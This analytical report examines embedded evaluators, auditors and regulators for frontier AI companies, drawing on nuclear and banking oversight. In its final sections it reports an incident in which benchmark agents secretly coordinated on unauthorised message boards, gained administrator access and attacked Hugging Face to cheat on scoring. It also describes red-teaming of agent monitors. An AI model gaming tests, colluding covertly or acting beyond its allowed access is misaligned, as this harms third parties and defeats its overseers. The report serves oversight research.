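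Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step unilaterally. Evaluators with ongoing, employee-like access would check whether the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training processes as well as its finished models. He also called on governments to require the same of other frontier developers.

He cited banking as a precedent, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. The comparison suggests that outsiders can work inside a company for years without halting its business. It gives less support to a voluntary scheme, because bank supervisors are officials with a legal right to information, and a bank cannot ask them to leave. Evaluators at Anthropic have only the rights the company has granted them, so in this respect they are closer to consultants.

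A law could close part of that gap. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. Because the list separates auditing from embedded evaluators, a company could not meet the requirement for embedded evaluators by hiring an auditor.

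Such a law would answer the objection that voluntary embedding penalises the companies that agree to it. Anthropic would gain, because its rivals would have to accept the same costs and risk of embarrassment. The evaluators would still be outside government, unlike the supervisors Wills wants. Lawmakers would have to decide who chooses the evaluators, who pays them and what happens when a company refuses a request.

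### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed

Anthropic began giving METR staff employee-like access in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It wants outsiders to examine the material and report their evidence and conclusions to the public.

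Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see in its systems, which is close to the parity that Charnock and colleagues recommend. The team is small compared with the 15–20 staff the Federal Reserve assigned to each of the largest banking firms, but larger than METR's March pilot, which had one evaluator.

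METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within categories fixed in advance, and it decides whether a passage falls within them. It has already used this power to remove most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Anthropic's conditions for independence include that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially. METR is funded by donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers. However, it uses large amounts of free model access from the companies it assesses, which sceptics may count as a form of support.

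Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, an evaluator that specialises in biological risks, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. Its largest announced partner is the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards and assess the models' alignment. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years.

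Together that comes to at least $400 million a year. At the salary assumed earlier for government supervisors, a 20-person team would cost $10 million a year. The Accenture money will pay for much more than one team at Anthropic, but money is clearly not the main obstacle to embedding evaluators. It may, however, make them less independent, since Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work. In the same announcement, Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

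On the day of the Accenture announcement, AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The letter calls on all frontier companies to embed evaluators from several organisations. The letter says the evaluators should keep full editorial control, and frontier companies should not own or govern their organisations, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings. A flat fee would meet the payment condition. Accenture might have more trouble with the condition on other business, because it helps companies deploy AI. It would fail that condition if Anthropic were a significant commercial partner in that work.

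Anthropic has acknowledged that no settled standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report or who should fund them. It aims to propose, by December 15, 2026, how governments could support them.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators employee-like access soon after Amodei did. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed support in more general terms. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models.

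Apollo has announced that six of its people will work within OpenAI for four months, looking for attempts by models to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. They will examine whether training encourages such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it occurs during internal deployment, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning could detect it. The agreement limits their access to a defined scope but lets Apollo publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work. That right is valuable because, if Apollo reports finding nothing, readers can judge how much it was able to examine.

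The writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners, but argued in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI had promised. He also noted that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling a White House accord without mentioning Altman's pledge. The Apollo terms support his argument. They provide four months of scoped access, which is much more than outside testers used to get, but is neither equal to employees' access nor a continuous presence. The arrangement could become a step towards both if OpenAI extends it.

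### An auditor by December 31

The agreement OpenAI cited is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Anthropic describes the relevant pledge as a commitment to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord originally set no dates, but on December 3 the White House published deadlines it had agreed with the companies (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

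By December 31, 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and should aim to have had an independent board committee meet to review compliance. These pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

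Hiring an auditor is a much smaller commitment than hosting a resident evaluator. A company could sign a contract on December 31, give the auditor documents in March and receive a report in the summer, without providing a desk, a company laptop or access to internal chat.

The accord requires only the auditor, so signatories can meet the deadline without hosting a resident evaluator. A company that does host one can presumably count that towards its pledge, since Anthropic's description mentions evaluators as well as auditors. Microsoft is not a signatory, so the accord does not commit it even to the auditor, though Nadella supports embedding evaluators.

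Auditors also need testable claims and a reliable way to test them. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Cotra points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report good results on alignment tests, but their training may have just taught the models to do well on those tests. Companies also don't usually make safety claims in a form that an outsider could clearly prove or disprove.

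Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building evaluations around such claims, which developers would first have to start making. A company might claim that its monitors review every action its agents take on live systems. An auditor could check that claim against a sample of records. An embedded evaluator could also ask which systems the company counts as live and look for agents working on systems it leaves out.

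## The case against relying on people placed inside the company

Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators drew objections within days. Some critics think evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill cannot restrain it. Others are more afraid of what a government would do with its own inspectors.

### Whether METR can check Anthropic

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, rejected Amodei's comparison of evaluators such as METR with bank supervisors. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not independent of Anthropic, has too few people, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. An outsider would need independence, enough staff, and authority the company cannot revoke to restrain it the way a bank supervisor can, so the comparison fails if Gyges is right about any one of these.

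The first concern about independence is personal relationships. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges praises METR's candour but thinks the disclosure understates the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest, as would one whose managers had that kind of history with the client's managers. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw by that standard.

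*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), published by Axios, reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. That addresses the timing but not the wider complaint that evaluators and AI companies draw on the same small circle. People in the field told Axios that the circle has always been small and that former company staff are well suited to the work. They are probably right, but that doesn't show that the evaluators are independent.

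Gyges also examines METR's financial links to the companies. METR uses their models for free, which Gyges thinks is worth millions of dollars. It also has an indirect link to Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving paid for a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and that programme gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving expected the money to reach METR, but admits that there is no proof.

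METR has many other donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts and Britain's AI Security Institute. METR's *Updates* record about $71 million in commitments over the six months to August 2026. If that sum includes the RAND grant, the grant is about a seventh of it, and METR could manage without it. METR's policy is also to disclose in its reports any conflict it cannot remove. The financial ties therefore look like a smaller problem than the friendships.

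Gyges contrasts METR's 35 or so employees, few of whom evaluate models, with Anthropic's thousands. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Even if Anthropic had only 2,000 employees, that would be one full-time evaluator for every 800 employees.

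Bank supervisors look worse by that measure, though. The Federal Reserve's dedicated team at JPMorgan Chase in 2014 had at most 20 people for more than 200,000 employees. Other agencies had examiners there too, but far too few to watch everyone. A small team can supervise a huge bank because the bank sends it regular reports and has to answer its questions. METR's numbers would matter less if Anthropic had to do the same.

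Gyges treats the evaluators' lack of authority as the least important objection, but it is the hardest to answer. Evaluators know that Anthropic can ask them to leave if they become too difficult. METR can hire more people and tighten its rules on conflicts of interest, but it cannot give itself a legal right to stay. Gyges thinks Anthropic could at least have signed an agreement giving an auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish. Henry Papadatos, who runs the research group SaferAI, made a similar point to Axios about the companies' voluntary disclosures. He welcomed them but thought they were insufficient because they depend on goodwill.

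Gyges goes further and suggests that the comparison with bank supervisors was meant to sabotage regulation. Amodei later called for a law on embedded evaluators, which is evidence against this.

METR has not always wanted the role that Gyges says it cannot fill. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said that it had not meant to claim it was providing meaningful oversight, and that nobody should think it had audited GPT-4 or Claude. The statement was about informal pilots, in which METR had much less access than it has now. But Cotra still describes a job quite unlike a bank supervisor's. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence about risk and publish as much of it as possible. Other scientists would have to trust that METR was not lying, but could judge for themselves whether its conclusion was right.

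This is a good answer to the complaint about friendships, because readers could catch a lenient conclusion by comparing it with the evidence, but it works only if the evidence is published. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's autumn assessment and said it did so to avoid helping other developers. METR published a table describing what it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers had to rely on METR's judgement on those points.

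### Who should design the oversight

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei probably means what he says, but argues that the AI industry should not design its own oversight, however good its leaders' intentions. Anthropic is ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf thinks each of Amodei's proposals would benefit the company, which could revise any that became inconvenient. He notes that Amodei wants the government to require other companies to adopt testing and auditing practices that Anthropic already has.

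A rule can be good even if it suits the company that proposes it. A more revealing test would be whether Anthropic supports rules that would disadvantage it, such as one giving an outside referee the final word on redactions.

Karpf also thinks the job would corrupt or defeat the people who took it. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn that much, he expects the money to come from funders with a stake in Anthropic. If they earn a fifth of that for similar work alongside Anthropic's staff, he thinks they will eventually apply to join the company, and those who remain evaluators will be outmatched.

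METR's fundraising weakens the first half of this dilemma. Its $71 million would pay 35 people $400,000 each for about five years if METR spent it on nothing else. Much of the money comes from donors with no obvious interest in Anthropic. But no charity could match the eight- or nine-figure offers that Karpf says top engineers receive. A company can also try to buy the evaluator itself. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, as Mowshowitz notes, and Goodfire turned it down.

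Karpf compares the inspectors to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001. Andersen earned large fees from Enron for consulting as well as auditing. The comparison fits Accenture, which Anthropic will pay, better than it fits METR. Karpf argues more broadly that monitoring fails unless a government can impose heavy fines. Amodei's proposed law could provide those penalties, but Karpf would still want someone other than Anthropic to decide what the law required.

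### When a clean report misleads

Gyges calls the METR arrangement a fig leaf, worrying that customers and politicians will see independent experts inside a company and assume the risks are under control. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, raised a similar objection to a plan for federal officials to examine models before release. A bad result would not necessarily have stopped a release, and Hatheway argued that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight.

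A clean report should reassure people more if the evaluators were likely to find a problem that existed. Suppose a company has a 20% chance of having a serious hidden problem, and the evaluators would find it half the time and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance of a problem falls to about 11%. If they would find it only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to about 18%, so readers have learned almost nothing. The two reports could look identical to someone who didn't know what access the evaluators had.

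Supporters see this danger too. Apollo Research concedes that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Apollo's right to describe the limits of its work at OpenAI should help careful readers, but it will help less with people who see only the announcement that evaluators are working inside the company.

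False reassurance does the most harm when it replaces something better. For example, the public could end up worse off if the evaluators' presence persuaded Congress to drop a law that gave officials a right to information. But in September 2026, Axios reported a general consensus that Washington was unlikely to act soon. For now, the realistic alternative to having evaluators may be less scrutiny, so the risk of false reassurance is a better reason to describe their limits honestly than to keep them out.

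### The fear of officials in the building

Other opponents worry more about the state. Ball argues that a centralised government regulator would be a poor choice on practical and political-economy grounds. He also cites people as different as Senator Ted Cruz and a scholar of "AI capitalism" for the idea that nobody should have absolute control over something as powerful as AI. An inspector who can only watch and report is far from having absolute control, so the objection applies more strongly to the supervisors Wills wants, who could revoke a developer's licence.

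The White House would like the industry to police itself, Curi reports. One official said the companies have the most expertise and, if they think the situation is so dire, have "every right, reason and ability to throttle their models". This argument relies on a company slowing down while its competitors carry on.

Hatheway objects more narrowly to the state's role. The plan she criticised might have put the National Security Agency and other security officials in charge of reviews, and she wants reviewers to examine privacy and the integrity of information as well as national security. She also objects to companies helping to design the reviews, and would prefer a network of independent institutes at universities and nonprofits, with their own computing power and stable funding.

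Recent events at the Commerce Department's testing center give some support to the fear of political interference. The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited a report in The Information. By November staff at the center were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

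None of this proves that anyone has changed a finding for political reasons. But an administration can evidently change whom government testers answer to without waiting for Congress, and outsiders cannot check for interference in research they never see. A resident inspector would be more useful than a tester to a president with a grudge against a company, because the inspector could read its internal messages and learn its plans.

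Private evaluators are also vulnerable to politics. Critics have attacked people at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that gives heavily to work on AI risk. Some White House officials think the existing evaluators are too close to the companies. If evaluators' access depended on the White House, officials who shared this view could replace them with evaluators friendlier to the administration.

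### Audits with a stated level of confidence

One alternative is to send in auditors who examine a company thoroughly and then leave. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors verify developers' claims about safety and security and compare their practices with relevant standards. The audits would cover the whole company, including its internal deployment of models and how it makes safety decisions. The paper does not oppose embedding, and its many contributors include people from METR and Apollo Research. But audits could provide much of the same information without a permanent presence.

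The paper's most useful idea is a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, which would show how much confidence to place in an audit. Level 1 is the best of current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At Level 2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and assess risks across the company. The paper recommends Level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At Level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but neither Level 3 nor Level 4 is feasible yet.

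Publishing each audit's level would do a lot to prevent false reassurance, because readers could see that a clean Level 1 report largely reflects what the company chose to share. Auditors who leave after a few weeks also have less time than resident inspectors to adopt the staff's outlook and fewer chances to overhear trade secrets.

But an auditor can miss what happens after they leave. Brundage and colleagues expect some audit conclusions to become misleading within days or weeks. They therefore propose that findings expire when their assumptions no longer hold, that serious incidents trigger new reviews, and that automated tools monitor the parts of a system that change fastest. Each of these measures a company accepts brings it closer to having a resident inspector.

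Audits also still have the problem of who pays for them. The paper calls for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company, and for cooling-off periods for people moving between companies and auditors in either direction. It also proposes a body to discipline auditors, modelled on the one Congress created for accountants after Enron. These measures would make audits more trustworthy, but a company that wanted to deceive a Level 2 auditor might still succeed.

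### Licensed certifiers

Under Ball's opt-in scheme of private certifiers, a developer would have to meet a heightened standard of care to earn protection from lawsuits. The government could license any number of certifiers, which would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking compliance. Ball expects this competition to test different approaches to governance.

This would discourage developers from throwing the inspector out, since a developer that left the scheme would lose its legal protection. Competing certifiers would also be harder for one administration to control than a single agency, though a hostile government could still withhold licences. The protection covers only misuse by customers. Hugging Face, or any other victim of a developer's own agents, could presumably still sue, so the developer would still have a reason to be careful during internal deployment.

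The main weakness is that developers could shop for a lenient certifier. Ball includes safeguards against this, but the government would have to enforce them, which would take some of the expertise it now lacks. Also, if courts rarely hold developers responsible for what their customers do, the scheme's protection from lawsuits will be worth little and few developers will join.

### A standing body with guaranteed access

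In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI, modelled on FINRA, the securities industry's self-regulator. Companies would submit models for tests of dangerous capabilities up to 30 days before release. Submission would be voluntary at first and later required for release in the United States.

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy accept that such a body could work but think its design will decide whether anyone trusts it. They wrote the piece for the Council on Foreign Relations, which takes no position of its own. Nguyen is a former AI official at the National Security Agency, and Tabassi is a former AI official at the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

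Their most relevant proposal is for each company to sign an agreement combining several years of funding with access to its models, including those it uses only internally, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. Companies now usually give evaluators access at their own discretion, one release at a time. Under the proposal, only non-industry funders would pay for writing the standards. Companies would pay for shared testing tools, and institutions such as RAND and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, would coordinate the evaluations.

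This partly answers Gyges's complaint about revocable access and Karpf's about letting the industry write its own rules. A company could still publicly withdraw unless a law required it to take part. A standing body's staff would also look at several companies, so they wouldn't be immersed in the culture of any one. Gyges might still object to RAND as a coordinator, because RAND has taken money from the same funder that Gyges objects to in METR's case.

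The body would still have to recruit from the same small pool of experts. Nguyen and colleagues want to make evaluation a stable career, with rules on conflicts of interest, so that people do not treat it as a step towards a job at an AI company. Because the science of testing is still unsettled, they also want the body to state that its early results deserve only provisional confidence. The body would have more secrets to lose than an evaluator at one company, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that access to unreleased models at every frontier company would make it one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

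### Five questions of fact

Supporters and opponents partly disagree about how far to trust governments and companies, which evidence may never settle. They also disagree about five things that evidence can help decide:

1. Would people on site see what matters, even if a company wanted to hide it and there were only a few of them?
2. Would they understand what they saw, given that researchers have no settled way to measure the most serious risks?
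3. Would they stay independent of people they work beside, may already know, and might want to work for?
4. Could they tell outsiders enough about secret models to be useful without helping competitors, spies or attackers?
5. Would anyone with the power to stop or change a project act on what they reported?

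## Would inspectors on site see what matters?

Inspectors have worked full-time at American nuclear plants for almost fifty years. Until the late 1970s, inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) travelled to the plants from five regional offices. They spent about a quarter of their time at the plants and most of the rest preparing inspections and writing them up. They therefore had to rely heavily on the owners' documents, according to *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979), a report by GAO, the agency that audits federal programmes for Congress.

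The NRC's predecessor began a trial of resident inspectors in June 1974. The NRC adopted the idea in 1977 and posted 20 inspectors to plants in 1978. The Three Mile Island accident the next year sped up the expansion, and by 1981 every operating site had resident inspectors, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*.

Each nuclear plant now has at least two resident inspectors. The NRC employs about 150 in all, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. On a typical day, residents visit the control room, read the operators' logbook, and watch staff test or repair equipment. They also go through the plant's corrective action documents, in which staff record problems and what they did about them. Employees can bring safety concerns directly to the residents. A resident can stay at one plant for at most seven years.

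GAO's 1979 review found that being on site regularly did not guarantee inspectors time to look around. Residents complained that the NRC kept them busy with routine record checks. One called many of the procedures "cookbook" and feared that inspectors would overlook serious problems while working through them. Residents also mostly worked the day shift, because covering a plant around the clock would have taken five or six inspectors.

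### Access like an employee's

A federal rule, 10 CFR 50.70, gives residents "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees" once they pass the usual identity, security and radiation checks. The plant's owner must also ensure that its staff and contractors do not tell anyone an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to. Both provisions appear in FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.50.70 Inspections*.

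The NRC interprets "equivalent" literally in its guidance. If a plant makes new employees take a training course or walk with an escort until they know the site, it may ask the same of an inspector. Plant owners raised some of the objections that AI companies raise now. They worried about commercial secrets, and one commenter argued that free access amounted to an unconstitutional search. The NRC answered that the law requires federal employees to keep such secrets, and that licence holders had agreed in advance to lawful inspections. No frontier developer needs a licence to train a model, so the government could not tell an AI company today that it had already agreed to be inspected.

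Charnock and colleagues cite the nuclear rule as a precedent for embedded evaluators, and their standard of parity with a company's own risk assessors closely resembles it. The ban on announcing inspectors would be harder to copy. The NRC supplies its residents' communication equipment, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), whereas METR's staff at Anthropic use the company's. An evaluator who uses a company account leaves a record of every file she opens, and Charnock and colleagues suggest logging evaluators' activity to protect secrets. A manager with access to those logs could learn which project interested her before she asked anyone a question. A developer could reduce this problem by letting only a few security staff read the logs and forbidding them to tell anyone else what the evaluators were looking at.

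### The corroded lid at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, had resident inspectors while acid was eating through the lid of its reactor vessel. The reactor's cooling water contained boric acid to help control the nuclear reaction, and some of the water leaked through three cracked tubes in the lid. In March 2002, workers found a spot where the acid had eaten through all of the carbon steel. The lid should have been 165 mm thick there, but only 6.35 mm of stainless steel lining remained, Nuclear Engineering International reported.

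An NRC team later found signs of corrosion dating from at least 1998. The plant's operator, FirstEnergy, had not properly removed acid deposits from the lid and had missed several chances to find the damage, according to Nuclear Engineering International. A nuclear expert at the Union of Concerned Scientists told Ideastream Public Media (2002) that the deposits were so thick in 1998 that staff could not see the metal. He said FirstEnergy had not reported those earlier signs to the NRC.

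Residents could not examine the lid while the reactor was running, but they could see signs of a problem elsewhere. Workers repeatedly had to replace filters clogged with rust-coloured particles and clean boric acid off the air coolers near the reactor. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) concluded that the inspectors knew of indications of leaks and corrosion but did not recognise their importance or fully pass the information on.

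In the autumn of 2001, NRC staff worried that the tubes at Davis-Besse had cracked and drafted an order to shut the reactor for an inspection. FirstEnergy resisted, and the NRC let the reactor run until February 16, 2002, according to the antinuclear group NIRS. In 2006, FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million and accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC while arguing for the delay.

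The official inquiries disagreed about how much blame the NRC deserved. In December 2002 its inspector general, Hubert Bell, criticised the decision to allow the delay. The commissioners replied in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003) that one of his five findings was partly right and the others were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". They had less to dispute in his second inquiry, into a refuelling shutdown in April 2000, when staff could examine the lid. In *Response to Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry Case No. 03-02S* (Collins, 2004), NRC staff agreed that the agency needed to get better at identifying such problems. Bell (2004) wrote that the staff's reply noted an "institutional failure" by the NRC during that shutdown.

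GAO thought the NRC should have found or prevented the corrosion, and blamed the failure on oversight that did not produce accurate information about the plant's condition. The NRC (2004) objected that a draft of GAO's report was not balanced.

The resident inspectors at Davis-Besse did see symptoms that a regional inspector might have missed, but they didn't work out what the symptoms meant, and the company misled the agency about the rest. A frontier developer could similarly mislead its inspectors by assuring them that a model's odd behaviour had a harmless cause, and they would need the original records to check.

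Famous failures are also a biased sample, because there is no inquiry when a resident notices a faulty valve and the plant repairs it. GAO noted in 1979 that the NRC had no definitive way to measure whether its inspections worked, and the new programme had to be judged on subjective evidence. The nuclear record therefore can't show how often residents miss things, though it can show how they do.

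### Fewer inspection hours since 2025

The NRC has cut back inspections by both residents and visiting teams. In 2025 it told inspectors to complete the minimum number of checks under each procedure, when previously they had aimed for somewhat more. In March 2026 the commissioners approved further cuts. Together with efficiencies already introduced and others proposed for security inspections, these reduce routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The agency cited the industry's improved performance since 2000 as the reason for the cuts, and it kept two residents at every operating plant.

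Specialists will visit less often. Engineering inspections will take 175 hours every three years, an average of about 58 hours a year, down from 280. Teams that examine how plants find and fix their own problems will come every three years instead of every two, with two members instead of four. These inspections had produced more findings than any other procedure, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The NRC will also document fewer findings of very low safety significance.

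Some of this is sensible if inspectors were spending hours on procedures that rarely found anything. But a clogged filter can look trivial to someone who has not seen a dozen similar reports. If inspectors record fewer minor problems, a later inspector is less likely to notice a pattern. In September 2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned in a letter whether the NRC had adequately evaluated the combined effect of its reforms on safety and independent oversight.

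Morgan Lewis adds that the next generation of reactors may have no resident inspectors. Supporters of resident inspectors for AI are therefore borrowing a model that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is relaxing. However, the NRC has had residents at plants since 1978, and AI regulators have no comparable experience.

### JPMorgan's losses in London

Bank examiners often depend on reports the bank prepares for them. In the 2012 "London Whale" case, a JPMorgan Chase office in London lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, which are bets on whether companies will pay their debts. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) had about 65 examiners on site at the bank but learned how large the bets were from news reports.

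*JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that the bank had not told the OCC about the nature and extent of the portfolio. The bank also left the portfolio's results out of standard reports and did not warn the OCC when the positions tripled in early 2012, from $51 billion to $157 billion. When examiners later asked questions, the bank gave some inadequate answers.

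The examiners had enough information to become suspicious anyway. The bank's reports showed that the office had repeatedly exceeded its risk limits, but the examiners did not investigate. They also did not challenge a new model that roughly halved the office's Value at Risk, its estimated loss on a bad day. When some routine reports stopped arriving, they did not notice at first.

The 65 examiners on site did not help much because they were looking at what the bank had chosen to report. Adding more might only have meant that the same reports were read more thoroughly. The examiners needed a complete list of the bank's trading portfolios, and they needed to ask routinely why limits had been broken. An evaluator at an AI company would similarly need a list of every model in use and every large experiment under way, including those the company did not consider risky.

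### Three weeks with the monitors

METR's three-week pilot at Anthropic in March 2026 was much narrower in scope than an inspection of a bank or a nuclear plant. One METR employee red-teamed, or deliberately tried to defeat, part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents working inside the company. This is how METR found the weaknesses that Charnock and colleagues cite when they argue for embedding evaluators.

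In October, METR announced a similar exercise at OpenAI. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent three weeks on OpenAI's system for detecting misbehaviour by agents. They too found several new vulnerabilities.

These results are encouraging because one or two visitors found things that each company's much larger group of knowledgeable staff had missed. However, each exercise covered a single system that the company had invited the visitors to attack. Neither exercise tested whether an evaluator would find a problem that the company was trying to hide, or one in a project the evaluator had never heard of.

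The results also don't show how many weaknesses remain. Two evaluators working separately could help estimate that. Suppose each finds six weaknesses and two of them are the same. The second evaluator found a third of the first one's weaknesses, so she probably found about a third of all the weaknesses, which suggests a total of about 18. Together they found ten, so about eight remain. The estimate is too low if some weaknesses are much harder to find than others, which seems likely, but it is more informative than either list alone.

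### How OpenAI missed the attack on Hugging Face

The Hugging Face incident is a better test of whether someone on site would notice danger in time. OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program by using one particular flaw. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be broken into that way. Agents stuck on impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

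*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other but found they could leave messages on an internal server from which they all downloaded software. About 1,200 agents used the main message board in July, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it.

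OpenAI had several chances to notice:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents are already using unauthorised message boards during training |
| June 26 | An agent gains administrator access to the software server |
| July 4–5 | Heavy traffic from agents causes an outage, and OpenAI opens a security investigation |
| July 6 | OpenAI switches to a fresh copy of the server, erasing the messages |
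| July 7 | OpenAI approves the restart of experiments |
| July 8 | Agents set up new message boards |
| July 11 | Hundreds of agents attack Hugging Face |
| July 13 | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |

OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). After the first problematic behaviour, OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models were responsible. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then. Staff had overlooked the earlier message boards for weeks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

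A resident inspector's best opportunity would have been between July 5 and July 7. Someone with access to the security investigation could have asked what the agents had written on the server and whether they could do it again after the restart. OpenAI already had a transcript from June 26 in which an agent discovered other agents using a bulletin board. An inspector who read it might have argued for a longer pause.

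But OpenAI's own staff had the same records and a strong reason to prevent another outage, and they still approved the restart. An inspector would have had to be more suspicious than they were, or luckier in choosing what to read. An inspector might have caught the problem, since METR's evaluators found weaknesses that company staff had missed, but it would be wrong to assume so.

After the restart there was much less time to catch the attack. July 11 was a Saturday, so an inspector who kept the hours of the early nuclear residents would probably have been at home. Agents work through nights and weekends, and within the day a new method of getting into Hugging Face's systems had grown into an attack with hundreds of participants. Only an automatic alarm could reliably have caught it at that stage. An inspector could have helped by checking beforehand that an alarm for such behaviour existed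 and that somebody would answer it on a Saturday.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI brought in outside investigators after the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, from July 29 to July 31. It invited the team back twice in August, first to clear up questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data and then to fill gaps the team had identified.

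OpenAI set the dates to be investigated, June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. These covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions or worked together, and whether the test had contributed. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. The team also did not assess OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. The investigators could therefore explain a lot about the agents, but little about why OpenAI had failed to stop them.

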